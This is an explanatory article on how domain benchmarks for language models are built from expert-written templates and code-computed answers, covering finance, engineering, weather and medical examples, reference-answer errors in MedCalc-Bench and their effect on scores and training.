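# Domain benchmarks built from expert-written templates and code-computed answers: how they are made and what their scores show

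## What a templated domain benchmark is

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on very broad data and then put to many different uses. The best known are large language models, which take in and produce text. Weather scientists have their own foundation models, trained on vast numerical records. Varambally, Fisher and colleagues (2025) say in *Zephyrus* that these weather models forecast better than traditional systems, but the models cannot discuss the weather in words.

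A benchmark is a set of questions with answers and a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a "phenomenon", the ability being measured. In GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, the task is to solve the problems, the metric is whether the final number matches exactly, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Researchers see only the answers and whether they match, and infer the reasoning ability from them.

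A domain benchmark tests models on a professional field such as finance, medicine or engineering, and its questions take a lot of expert work. For *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), experts with at least five years in their field drafted a reference answer to each of 62 questions, and at least two more experts reviewed every answer, making at least 186 drafts and reviews in total. Grading can also require new work for each model tested. For an earlier set of 100 questions on nuclear topics, people had to grade every response on a five-step scale. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) describes the trade-off: expert-written questions are good but take a lot of work to extend, while automatic generation takes little work but may lower the quality.

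To make a template, an expert writes a question with blanks and code that computes the answer. A computer can then fill in the blanks any number of times to produce new problems. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,250 engineering problems generated from 150 such templates.

### One template, worked by hand

Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025), in *FinChain*, built a finance benchmark on this plan. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, a study of which fillings make models fail, print one of its templates in full. Slightly reworded, it runs:

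> {company} has an income tax expense of {expense} for the year. Its taxes payable were {start} at the start of the year and {end} at the end. How much cash did it pay in taxes?

Each blank in braces is a slot, and the template consists of the text and the rules for filling its slots. In the version that Mondorf and colleagues used, the company comes from a list of well-known names, and the expense runs from 25,000 to 50,000 dollars in steps of 5,000. The opening balance runs from 5,000 to 10,000 and the closing balance from 8,000 to 16,000, both in steps of 100, and the closing balance may not be smaller than the opening one. Filling every slot produces an instance, a finished question for a model to answer. These rules allow 23,526 different sets of numbers for every company name.

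The accounting is simple. Tax expense is the tax that belongs to the year, whether or not the company has paid it yet. Taxes payable is what it still owes on a given day. If that debt has grown, the company has put off part of the year's bill, and the cash it paid is smaller than the expense by the same amount:

cash paid = expense − (end − start)

Suppose a company has a tax expense of 30,000 and its taxes payable rise from 6,000 to 9,000 over the year. Its tax debt grew by 3,000, so it paid 30,000 − (9,000 − 6,000) = 27,000. If taxes payable end the year at 11,000 instead, it paid 30,000 − (11,000 − 6,000) = 25,000. The reasoning is the same, but a model that had only memorised 27,000 would get the second case wrong.

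The code that does this subtraction is the ground-truth program, and its output is the reference answer. "Reference" is more accurate than "correct" because the program can contain a mistake. If the programmer had left out the brackets, the program would compute 30,000 − 9,000 − 6,000 = 15,000, and a model that gave the correct answer of 27,000 would be marked wrong. Correct answers to every other instance would also be marked wrong, because the mistake changes each reference answer by twice the opening balance, which is at least 10,000 dollars.

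The last part is the grader, a procedure that extracts the model's answer from its response and decides whether it matches the reference answer. Graders usually allow for rounding. Xie and colleagues accept anything within 5 percent, which here means 25,650 to 28,350. Mondorf and colleagues allow about 1 percent on the same templates, so an answer of 26,500 would pass only under the 5 percent rule.

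### Three kinds of template

The tax question is a formula-based template, meaning that the reference answer follows from the slot values alone, and anyone who knows the rule can check it with a calculator. FinChain's 290 templates are all formula-based, with five for each of 58 topics across 12 areas of finance. EngTrace uses formula-based templates too, but its programs must also make sure that the sampled quantities describe something physically possible.

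The answer to a question made from a data-backed template depends on the data attached to it as well as its wording. ZephyrusBench, a weather benchmark built by Varambally and colleagues, contains the template "Which {geofeature} experienced the {extremum_direction} average {variable}?" One instance concerns the continent with the highest average surface temperature, and the reference answer is Africa, at 303.5 kelvin (about 30 °C). The ground-truth program computes this answer for the period attached to the question, and the answer may change for another period. It uses data from 1979 to 2022 in ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of the world's weather. A model therefore needs access to the data and a way to run code on it, and general knowledge of climate is of limited help. Three of the benchmark's 49 tasks instead require written forecasts or climate outlooks, which the grader compares with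 reports published by weather agencies.

Text-backed templates keep the question fixed and change the document. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) pairs 55 calculators that doctors use, such as risk scores and dosage conversions, with patient notes to make 1,047 instances. One note describes a 37-year-old man with swollen feet and a puffy face, and the task is to calculate his LDL cholesterol concentration. The rule is total cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol minus a fifth of the triglycerides. The note gives 215, 10 and 385, so the answer is 215 − 10 − 385/5 = 128. GPT-4, the strongest model in that test, found all three numbers and wrote the right formula but gave 142 as the result.

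That failure shows that such a question involves several tasks. A model has to know the rule, find the right values in several hundred words of clinical prose, and do the arithmetic correctly. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) accordingly treats MedCalc-Bench as a joint test of extraction and exact execution, not of medical knowledge alone. The reference answers can also be wrong in more ways, because the values may be extracted incorrectly or the code may be faulty. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the calculator programs.

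### What falls outside the definition

A fixed hand-written question has one wording and one answer, and no code recomputes the answer if a number changes. Many benchmarks reasonably consist of such questions, since plenty of professional knowledge can't be reduced to a formula. But a fixed set can leak into the training data of later models, and each question gives a model only one chance to answer correctly.

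Language models can also write test questions without templates. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3 percent included items that people had written by hand for the purpose, and 31.2 percent included items that a language model had generated. When a model invents both the question and its answer, no independent calculation supports the answer. Language models also help to make templates. Xie and colleagues used one to draft FinChain's templates, which finance experts then corrected, and 30 of the 49 tasks in ZephyrusBench came from a partly automatic process that people checked. Both still count as templated benchmarks because a program computes the reference answers from stated values.

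Benchmarks that grade open-ended work by rubric differ more from templated ones. A rubric is a list of points that a good response should contain, and a person or another model judges whether each is there. *MechBench* (2026), a test on parallel mechanisms (machines in which several linkages jointly move one platform), uses exact matching for some items, program checks for others and rubrics for its open-ended questions. With a rubric, graders can give credit for an explanation or a design choice, but this brings back the judgement that code-computed answers were meant to remove. Templates avoid that judgement by leaving out anything a program can't settle. Gull and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they call their problems examination-style by construction.

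### Where the method came from

Researchers generated questions and answers together well before the current language models existed. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) simulated a small world in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up, and used the simulator to produce short stories with questions about them. Nobody had to write an answer key for the 20 toy tasks, known as bAbI, because the simulator tracked where Mary was and could therefore answer "Where is Mary?" For *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) used pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. They wrote 90 families of questions, each with a small program and about four wordings, and ran the programs on a machine-readable description of every scene to produce nearly a million questions. They warned that a good score was not an end in itself, because a system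 built by hand for these scenes might do well on them and fail everywhere else. For *emrQA*, Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018) derived 680 templates from questions that physicians had asked about medical records. Paying experts to annotate long records afresh was not feasible, so they filled the templates from annotations that experts had already made for other purposes, which produced more than 400,000 question-and-answer pairs.

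By 2024 the worry had become that models were memorising test questions. Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 problems in MATH, a widely used mathematics test, as code that can generate new versions. One original problem is to find the probability that the two E's in a random arrangement of SIXTEEN are not adjacent, which is 5/7. The rewritten version accepts any word with exactly two E's and returns (n − 2)/n, where n is the number of letters. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and drew 50 instances from each to see how much scores changed when only the names and numbers were different. FinChain and EngTrace both adopted this design in 2025, but they were not based on existing question sets, so their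 makers had to decide what a field consists of before writing templates for it. EngTrace has since grown, and its October 2026 version covers five branches of engineering.

### What a score may be asked to support

Suppose a model scores 95 percent on a benchmark of this sort. People may cite the figure in support of four quite different claims.

1. The model answered these instances correctly. This is close to plain observation, and it holds as long as the reference answers are right and the grader is fair.

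2. The model is reliable across values, so that it would also solve the same problem with other numbers. An average can hide a failure here. On EngTrace, Gull and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a final-answer score of 0.988 and GPT-5.4 mini 0.969, which looks like a tie. Yet DeepSeek's model solved all 15 instances of 90 percent of the templates, and GPT-5.4 mini managed that for 72 percent. Fifteen in a row is a strict standard, admittedly: a model that was right 97 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would meet it on only about 63 percent of templates.

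3. The model is skilled in the domain. Getting the tax question right takes two subtractions and one accounting rule, and it is a long step from there to "financial reasoning". Researchers often take the step without comment. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they mostly report benchmark results as if these were the same thing as capabilities, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts the habit with psychology, where a test score has to meet a whole set of conditions before anyone may read it that way. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4 percent offered evidence that the test measured what its makers said it did.

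4. The model is useful at work. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks in the same review used complete real-world tasks, so this claim usually rests on evidence from somewhere else. Khandekar and colleagues were careful about it with their own test: a model that fails MedCalc-Bench should not do medical calculations at all, they wrote, but a model that passes has met only a necessary condition.

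## Writing the templates

Building a templated benchmark involves choosing the tasks, writing a question for each, deciding what can fill the slots, ruling out fillings that make no sense, setting the difficulty, sampling the instances and checking the result. Experts may do nearly all of this work or only a small part of it.

ZephyrusBench, FinChain and EngTrace each divided the work differently, and the hospital benchmark *EHRSQL* divided it in a fourth way. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) polled hospital staff for it about what they look up in electronic health records. These records are stored in a database that people search with queries in a language called SQL, so the ground-truth program of an EHRSQL template is a query. Arabov (2026) used FinChain's format in *RusFinChain*, a benchmark on Russian finance.

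| Benchmark | Templates or task types | What the experts did | What language models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZephyrusBench, hand-made part | 19 | Advised the graduate student who wrote questions and code | Nothing in the writing |
| ZephyrusBench, semi-automatic part | 30 | The research team reviewed questions and code | Picked claims out of weather reports, wrote the code |
| FinChain | 290 | Curated topics, reviewed and corrected templates | Proposed topics, drafted templates |
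| EngTrace | 150 | Wrote the templates, set difficulty, certified the result | Selected the subject areas, screened the templates |
| EHRSQL | 230 | Hospital staff submitted questions | Produced extra wordings |
| RusFinChain | 860 | Curated topics, reviewed templates | Proposed topics |

An "expert" may be an author, an adviser, a reviewer or a survey respondent, and these roles protect against different faults. An author can avoid writing an unrealistic task. A reviewer sees only what somebody else has proposed, so is more likely to catch a wrong formula than to notice that an important task is missing. Survey respondents know which questions come up at work, but they can't check queries they never see.

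### Choosing the tasks

For EngTrace, Gull and colleagues took candidate topics from accreditation criteria, standard textbooks and the specifications of the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, an American licensing exam. They then told three language models to act as senior curriculum designers and name the most fundamental topics. A majority vote produced a list of 15 domains and 42 areas. The same models scored each area's importance within its domain, and areas with higher scores received more templates. Experts wrote every template, but language models strongly influenced the choice of topics. Keeping only three domains per branch left out circuit analysis in electrical engineering and heat transfer in mechanical engineering, both standard subjects in those degrees.

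Xie and colleagues defined FinChain's 12 areas of finance from the literature and their own experts' advice. A language model then helped to propose topics within each area, and finance experts cut the list to 58 topics.

The 49 task types in ZephyrusBench come from two sources. For 19 of them, a graduate student wrote the template and the code, and a domain expert helped choose realistic queries. These range from looking up the highest temperature in a place to running a climate simulator twice, once with an artificial disturbance at one spot, and reporting how much the disturbance changed the later weather. For the other 30, Varambally and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read reports from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, and pick out claims that measurements could confirm or refute. They turned the claims into templates, a language model wrote the code for each, and people reviewed both.

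The semi-automatic route produced more task types, but the types are much alike. Sixteen of the 30 are yes-or-no forecasts, and most of these compare a mean or a maximum with a threshold or with another region. One type is about whether a variable will exceed a threshold anywhere in a region, and another is about whether the variable's maximum in the region will exceed a threshold, which is the same question. The 30 types supply only 490 of the 2,230 instances. The other 78 percent come from the 19 types that the student wrote.

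To choose the tasks, Lee and colleagues asked staff at Konyang University Hospital in South Korea to phrase what they often look up in patient records as questions to a voice assistant. The 222 valid respondents included doctors, nurses, and people who handle insurance and records. They did not see how the database was organised, which made it harder for them to tailor their questions to its contents. But the instructions discouraged vague questions, questions that need outside knowledge, and questions about the reasons behind clinical decisions.

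The poll produced 1,742 questions. Lee and colleagues merged those that differed only in phrasing into 174 templates that the database can answer. They made another 56 from questions it can't answer, such as those about a drug's side effects or the date of a patient's next check-up. These 56 have no ground-truth program, and the right response is to decline. This matters in a hospital because a confident wrong answer could affect treatment.

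Hospital staff did not suggest every template. Where someone had asked how many lab tests a patient had, Lee and colleagues added the same question about prescriptions. They also merged repeated questions, so a question would become a single template whether one nurse or fifty had submitted it. EHRSQL is therefore good evidence of the kinds of question that come up in one hospital, but much less so of how often they come up.

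### Wording the question

The question must contain everything needed to solve it and have only one reasonable reading. When Xie and colleagues had a language model draft templates, they asked it to write a question with placeholders, define the range of each variable, add constraints that keep the problem solvable, and write a solution that Python can run. The drafts repeatedly left out a number the calculation needed, asked for several answers at once, mixed currencies, or relied on the conventions of one country. The team revised the drafts before any expert review, giving every template one answer to find and an American setting.

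A question that is clear to its writer can also become ambiguous when it is turned into a template. Lee and colleagues removed a template that asked when a patient "got" an unnamed item, because the item could be a drug, a lab test or something else, and each is stored in a different database table.

They then varied the wording of the templates. People wrote an average of 21 rewordings per template, and language models and translation programs used these to produce more. Three groups of crowd workers judged the machine-made versions, and only versions that all three groups passed went into the benchmark, about 47 per template. Lee and colleagues concede that the tools were built for everyday language, so the rewordings contain less medical jargon than hospital staff would use.

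Gull and colleagues did much less to vary the wording of EngTrace, where each question uses the wording its code produces. To check whether this mattered, they later reworded 275 instances from 114 templates, keeping every number, unit and symbol. No model's score changed significantly. For current models and self-contained engineering problems, one careful wording seems to be enough.

### Slots, ranges and constraints

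In one of FinChain's basic compound-interest templates, the sum invested is a whole number of dollars from 1,000 to 7,000, the annual interest rate is from 2 to 8 percent in steps of 0.01 percentage points, and the term is one, two or three years. These ranges allow 6,001 × 601 × 3, or about 10.8 million, combinations of numbers, not counting the different names for the investor and the project. Mondorf and colleagues had to make some of FinChain's ranges coarser before searching for difficult combinations.

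Ranges alone are not enough when slots depend on one another. In a harder FinChain template, an investor deposits one sum, adds a second some years later, and wants to know the total interest at the end. Suppose the investor deposits 4,000 dollars for five years at 6 percent a year, compounded yearly, and adds 1,000 dollars after two years. The first deposit grows to 4,000 × 1.06⁵ = 5,352.90. The second has three years to grow and reaches 1,000 × 1.06³ = 1,191.02. The total is 6,543.92, and subtracting the 5,000 deposited leaves 1,543.92 in interest.

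Suppose the code had drawn year seven for the second deposit, two years after the account closes. The formula would still compute 1,000 × 1.06⁻² = 890.00 and give the total interest as 1,242.90. The code would raise no error, and nothing in the result would show that the question is nonsense. Xie and colleagues prevent this by drawing the term first, from three to seven years, and then drawing the deposit year from the years before the last one.

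Engineering templates need more constraints than financial ones. If code drew a metal's stiffness and Poisson's ratio (how much a bar narrows as it stretches) separately, it could describe a metal that doesn't exist. EngTrace's code picks a named material, such as 6061-T6 aluminium, from a handbook table and takes all its properties from the same entry. Other constraints come from the problem's assumptions. In a queueing problem, customers must arrive more slowly than the server can handle them, or the queue would grow forever and have no average length. For a film of liquid running down a surface, the code draws values, calculates the flow, and draws again until the maximum velocity is below 10 metres per second and the Reynolds number, which indicates whether a flow is smooth or turbulent, is below 1,500.

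Some limits take real work to set. An EngTrace template on storm drainage uses the rule

Q = C × i × A / 360

where Q is the peak flow of water in cubic metres per second, C is the share of rain that runs off the land, i is the rainfall in millimetres per hour, and A is the area in hectares. With C = 0.10, i = 25 and A = 2, the flow is 0.0139. The template rounds to two decimals, so its reference answer would be 0.01, which is 28 percent too low. The code therefore ties the ranges together. The area must be at least 0.52/C and the rainfall at least 43.2/(C × A). For C = 0.10, that means at least 5.2 hectares, and for an area of that size at least 84 millimetres of rain per hour, which gives a flow of 0.12. The price is a skew in the instances: land that sheds little water turns up only with a large area or a violent storm.

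A constraint can also exclude valid cases. In the tax template as Mondorf and colleagues used it, taxes payable may not fall over the year, although the formula still works when they do. A company whose tax debt drops from 9,000 to 6,000 dollars has paid 3,000 more than its expense for the year. Xie and colleagues list mistaking a decrease for an increase as one of the errors that models make in finance, and this constraint leaves out the instances that would best reveal it. In a GSM-Symbolic template on peeling and frying shrimps, by contrast, the total has to divide evenly by the number that fit in the pan, which does little more than prevent fractional batches.

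Data-backed templates are less prone to absurd values because the values come from records, but a query may return nothing. EHRSQL's code fills its slots in three stages. For a template on the most frequent procedures after a diagnosis, it first sets how many procedures to list, say five. Next it chooses time expressions, such as "last year" and "within the same hospital visit". Last, it draws the diagnosis from the database and runs the query. The question enters the benchmark only if the query returns at least one answer. This filter removes pointless questions, but it also removes questions whose correct answer is that no records match. ZephyrusBench keeps such questions, and the correct answer is an empty list when no region qualifies.

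The assembled questions can still be clumsy. One EHRSQL instance concerns patients "diagnosed with hypotension nos earlier since 2104 within 2 months". The year is odd because privacy protections on the records had scattered the dates over a century. Lee and colleagues moved all admissions into the years 2100 to 2105 and set the present to the last minute of 2105, so that phrases like "this month" have a definite meaning. They also invented the hospital charges, because the databases had no table that suited the insurance staff's questions. For each kind of event, they drew an average cost at random and then varied individual costs around it. Questions about this table can test whether a model can retrieve and add up costs, but the answers are not evidence of what treatment costs.

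### When one slot changes the solution

A slot is supposed to vary a problem without turning it into a different one. Mondorf and colleagues found that some of EngTrace's templates broke this rule. In one of them, a slot with two possible values decides whether the solver must find how far a rod stretches under a given load, or the largest load that keeps the stretch within a given limit. Both rest on the same law:

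stretch = load × length / (cross-section × stiffness)

A steel rod 2 metres long, with a cross-section of 100 square millimetres and a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, stretches by 1 millimetre under a load of 10,000 newtons. In one version of the problem, the solver calculates the stretch from the load. In the other, the solver knows that the rod may stretch by 1 millimetre and has to rearrange the formula to find the load.

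A template that switches between two problems would spoil a comparison of different fillings, so Mondorf and colleagues split such templates in two. EngTrace had 90 templates in three branches at the time. The researchers selected 100 templates for their tests from the larger set that splitting produced.

Gull and colleagues regard the same feature as a strength. In the October 2026 version, 92 of the 150 templates produce instances that differ in the reasoning they require, and some of the differences go well beyond rearranging a formula. One template concerns pumps that fail at random, and a slot sets whether they are connected in series or in parallel. If three pumps are in series, the station stops when any one fails, so the failure rates add up. With a rate of 0.5 failures per 1,000 hours for each pump, the expected time to failure is 1,000/1.5, or about 667 hours. If two such pumps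 run in parallel, the station stops only when both have failed. The first failure takes 1,000/1.0 = 1,000 hours on average and the remaining pump lasts another 2,000, so the expected total is 3,000 hours. A solver who had learned only to add failure rates would get the parallel version wrong.

Both choices are defensible, but they give "template" different meanings. A model that solves eight of 15 instances of a single-path template is unreliable at one problem. With the pump template, the same result might mean that the model always solves the series version and never the parallel one. Gull and colleagues therefore use only the 58 single-path templates to examine how often a model solves some instances of a problem and fails others.

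### Setting the difficulty

FinChain has two basic, two intermediate and one advanced template for each topic, with levels based on the number and complexity of the steps. Even the advanced solutions are short, averaging 3.90 steps, compared with 2.97 at the intermediate level and 2.01 at the basic level.

EngTrace sets difficulty levels by a more explicit procedure. Three experts, including the template's writer, separately rate it from 1 to 3 on the difficulty of its concepts, the difficulty of its mathematics and the length of its reasoning. EngTrace takes the middle rating for each, and the sum of these three ratings sets the level: 3 or 4 is Easy, 5 or 6 Intermediate, and 7 to 9 Advanced. For example, ratings of 1, 2 and 2 for concepts, 1, 1 and 2 for mathematics, and 2, 2 and 3 for length give middle ratings of 2, 1 and 2, which add up to 5, so the template is Intermediate. A formula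 printed in the question doesn't count towards the difficulty, and the drainage template, which prints its formula, is Easy. Language models also rate the templates, but a disagreement only sends the template back to the experts. The experts fixed every level before any of the tested models ran, so the test results could not affect the levels.

The difficulty levels predict results only loosely. All 11 models scored lower on Advanced than on Easy templates, by 0.006 to 0.181 on a 0-to-1 scale, but for most of them the gap was too small to rule out chance. The length of the derivation predicted results better. When Gull and colleagues pooled the models, each additional intermediate quantity raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth.

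In ZephyrusBench, a task's difficulty level depends on how complicated the required tool use is. Seven task types are Easy, 33 are Medium and nine are Hard, but the Hard types supply 965 instances and the Medium types only 472. A plain average over all instances therefore gives the Hard types 43 percent of the weight, although they make up less than a fifth of the types. Averaging over types instead would give a different overall score from the same answers.

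### Drawing the instances

The simplest way to draw instances is to run the code with random values until there are enough, but if a template has several solution paths, this may produce fourteen instances of one path and one of another. Gull and colleagues generated 100 draws per template, grouped them by path and form of answer, and took 15 by picking from each group in turn. They skipped 549 repeated questions and 35 whose solutions contained a value exactly halfway between two rounded values. All 2,250 instances are different, though 61 pairs from the same template have the same wording and numbers within 5 percent of each other.

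They also kept the seed, the number that determines all the random draws, private because anyone with both the code and the seed could regenerate the test and train a model on it. Before release, they published a digital fingerprint of the seed and of every instance so outsiders can later confirm that nobody swapped the questions.

### Expert review

A few hours spent reviewing templates can prevent errors in thousands of instances. Ten people reviewed FinChain's templates. Xie and colleagues describe three as industry professionals and seven as graduate students, although two of the seven profiles list only a bachelor's degree. All three professionals work in quantitative research, analysis or trading, while the templates also cover subjects such as financial reporting and personal finance. The ten reviewers went through 20 templates together, then divided up the other 270, with one person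 checking each.

Reviewers found faults in 29 of the 290 templates. The most common were inconsistent units or rounding (12 cases) and unclear names or comments in the code (nine). Five templates used the wrong financial formula, such as simple interest where the question called for compound interest. Most templates had only one reviewer, so it is unknown how many faults a second would have found.

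To test their reviewers, Gull and colleagues added four deliberately defective templates to the 30 in each of the five branches. Three experts per branch examined the templates without knowing which were defective, and every expert rejected all four. Each expert also solved one instance of every template by hand before seeing the official solution. Of the 504 results that could be compared, 459 were within 1 percent of the official answer. The review took six rounds, ending when all three experts in each branch had approved all 30 templates.

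Language models first screened the 150 EngTrace templates and passed 147. In the first round of expert review, a majority of the experts rejected 15 of those 147, or about 10 percent. FinChain had a similar share of faulty templates, although a language model drafted its templates and domain experts wrote EngTrace's by hand. The two reviews applied different standards, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Even so, templates written by one expert need to be checked by another.

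The questions in EHRSQL came from a poll of hospital staff, who took no part in writing or reviewing the queries. Four graduate students wrote them over five months. For each database, one person wrote each query and another reviewed it. The students had to decide what the questions meant in terms of the data, including which column stands for which medical event and how to rank results, and such decisions can change an answer.

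### Moving a benchmark to another country

Xie and colleagues removed national differences from FinChain by making everything American. RusFinChain instead uses rubles, Russian company names and local rules. It has 860 templates on 172 topics in 17 domains, and the code produced three to ten instances of each template, 5,280 in all.

Arabov kept FinChain's five-template structure but replaced its questions. About half of the templates come from a Russian-language textbook that Arabov co-wrote and that teachers at a university in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, have used for several years. Students there worked through the problems and reported mistakes and unclear wording. None of the other four benchmarks had this kind of testing. The remaining templates come from other textbooks, university courses and professional experience.

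How much the move matters depends on the topic. In the example that Arabov prints, Mikhail invests 50,000 rubles for two years at 7.5 percent a year, compounded quarterly. Only the name and the currency are Russian, so a model that can solve FinChain's interest problems and read Russian should solve this one. In taxation and financial regulation, however, the rules themselves may differ between countries. These two domains supply 780 instances, about 15 percent of the benchmark.

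Three experts reviewed the templates, but Arabov did not calculate their agreement. The reported averages of 2.01, 2.97 and 3.90 steps per level are identical to FinChain's, which is hard to explain because the templates are different and there are almost three times as many. Nobody inspected the 5,280 instances one by one. Arabov writes that they are all guaranteed to be mathematically sound because each inherits the correctness of its template, but this holds only if the template is correct. In the problem about Mikhail's investment, the printed answer is 58,123.45 rubles, but the formula printed beside it, 50,000 × 1.01875⁸, gives 58,011.08.

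## Computing the correct answers

A reference answer is the ground-truth program's output for the slot values and any data the template uses. It is reproducible if the same inputs always give the same output. It is faithful if the program computes the formula the template's writer intended. It is correct if that formula, applied to those inputs, answers the question.

Running code makes an answer reproducible almost automatically, but it doesn't guarantee the other two properties. The tax program with the missing brackets is reproducible but not faithful, because it returns 15,000 dollars instead of 27,000 every time. Drawing fresh numbers only produces more wrong answers, but testing extreme values would expose the fault. With an expense of 25,000 and taxes payable rising from 10,000 to 16,000, the program returns −1,000 instead of 19,000.

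When a faithful program answers the wrong question, the code itself gives no sign of it. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, print such a case from MedCalc-Bench. High blood sugar draws water into the blood and dilutes its sodium, so doctors adjust the measured sodium for it:

corrected sodium = measured sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100)

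The patient in this case has a sodium of 141 and a glucose of 33, so the formula gives 141 + 0.024 × (33 − 100) = 139.392, which matches the reference answer. The formula and arithmetic are right, but the question has no meaningful answer because a glucose of 33 is dangerously low and causes no dilution to correct for.

### How MedCalc-Bench got its answers

MedCalc-Bench is the best case to study because other researchers have since checked its answers and code. Khandekar and colleagues started from more than 180,000 public patient notes, which included published case reports, exam vignettes and invented cases. GPT-3.5 selected notes that suited each of the 55 calculators. GPT-4 extracted the values each calculator needed, and medical professionals verified and corrected them. A Python script for each calculator then computed the answer.

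This search found usable notes for only 34 of the 55 calculators. Ten of the other 21 use an equation, and the team generated 20 notes for each of these from a text template. The remaining 11 add up points for symptoms and conditions, and clinicians wrote 20 notes for each. About 40 percent of the 1,047 test instances therefore use notes created for the benchmark. The template notes were generated from known values, so nobody had to extract those values from the text.

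Elsewhere, a misread value goes straight into the script. One question asks for the anion gap, a measure of excess acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin:

corrected gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate + 2.5 × (4 − albumin)

The note lists a sodium of 136, a chloride of 101, a bicarbonate of 5 and a haemoglobin of 17.1, but no albumin. GPT-4 apparently used the haemoglobin value as the albumin, and the script computed a reference answer of 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75. The human reviewers missed the mistake, but a simple range check would have caught it, because an albumin of 17.1 grams per decilitre is physiologically impossible. A model that correctly replied that the albumin value was missing would be marked wrong.

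### Checking the answers

Ye and colleagues audited all 1,047 test instances of the original release in three phases. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each reference answer against the note, the question and the extracted values, with access to web search. They ran it five times per instance and counted a likely error when at least four runs marked the answer as wrong. This flagged 279 instances, or 26.6 percent, spread over 40 of the 55 calculators. Only 34 calculators had notes from the public collection, so at least six of those 40 had notes written for the benchmark. Misreading of real case reports therefore can't explain all the flagged instances. In one script, for instance, the code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one value twice.

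In the second phase, the same model computed every answer without seeing the old one. It could search the web, run Python, and reply that the note did not allow an answer. The researchers again ran it five times and normally required four runs to agree, which they did for 887 instances. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the old by more than 5 percent, and in another 66 the model replied that the note did not allow an answer. These 286 instances make up 27.3 percent of the test set, counting the old answers to the 160 instances without agreement as right, and 32 percent of the 887.

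Three physicians then worked through 50 cases in which the old and new answers disagreed strongly. A single physician handled each case, usually without seeing either answer. The physicians' results matched the old answers in 10 cases (20 percent) and the new ones in 37 (74 percent). These percentages don't describe the benchmark as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose the most contentious cases.

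Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27 percent of the reference answers are likely wrong or impossible to compute, but "at least" is a little strong. The physicians agreed with the old answer in a fifth of the cases they reviewed. If the same were true of all 286, about 229 of the old answers, or 22 percent, would be wrong. Errors among the 160 undecided instances would raise the figure. All five runs of the model could also misapply a scoring rule in the same way, and the vote would then confirm the mistake. A fair estimate is about a quarter of the reference answers.

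Some of the disputed questions have several defensible answers. Many patient notes cover weeks of care, and the question doesn't specify whether to compute the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Medical rules also change. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to an equivalent amount of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied a methadone dose above 60 milligrams a day by 12, while the current guideline multiplies it by 4.7 and includes a warning that the conversion is unreliable at high doses. A daily dose of 70 milligrams therefore converts to 840 milligrams of morphine under the older guidance and 329 under the current guideline. A program can apply either rule, but the question has to specify which one to use.

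These errors affect models' scores. Ye and colleagues took responses to the 887 instances from four leading models of February 2026 and graded the same responses against both the old and the corrected answers. The models scored between 62.5 and 69.4 percent against the old answers and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. Most of the corrected answers came from another language model, so some of the gain may reflect errors that the models share. Shared errors are unlikely to account for most of the gain, given the 74 percent agreement with physicians on the hardest disputes.

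### Training on wrong answers

Developers also use benchmark answers to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program rewards the attempts whose answers match the reference, and training makes similar attempts more likely. If the reference answer is wrong, the program rewards attempts that make the same mistake.

To measure the effect, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 MedCalc-Bench training instances, with the same settings and problem order. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones.

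| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on recomputed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 instances with recomputed answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies scored 28 percent on the physicians' cases before this training, so even training on the faulty answers improved accuracy. The 13.5-point gap on these cases is the cleanest comparison because physicians supplied the answers. The gap is likely to be smaller on other cases, since the two sets of answers differ most here. The reported interval for the gap, 10.6 to 16.6 points, seems to reflect fluctuations in accuracy late in training, and it is too narrow to include the uncertainty from testing on only 50 cases.

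The second copy had an advantage on the 887 instances because the test answers came from the same process as its training answers. Its lead shrank to about one point across a medical exam benchmark and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench. The second copy scored higher in every test, but results from one small model can't show how large the effect is in general.

### Checking the code

Krohn-Grimberghe compared the script for each of the 55 calculators with its clinical source and wrote tests for it. The paper reports over 20 errors, but its breakdown adds up to exactly 20.

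| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula or logic | 9 | A unit conversion uses a molecular weight of 548.66 for bilirubin, and the right value is 584.66 |
| Implementation | 5 | A misspelled label removes the points for liver disease |
| Threshold or boundary | 3 | A bleeding score gives 4 points where the rule gives 6 |
| Precision or rounding | 3 | A steroid conversion rounds too early |

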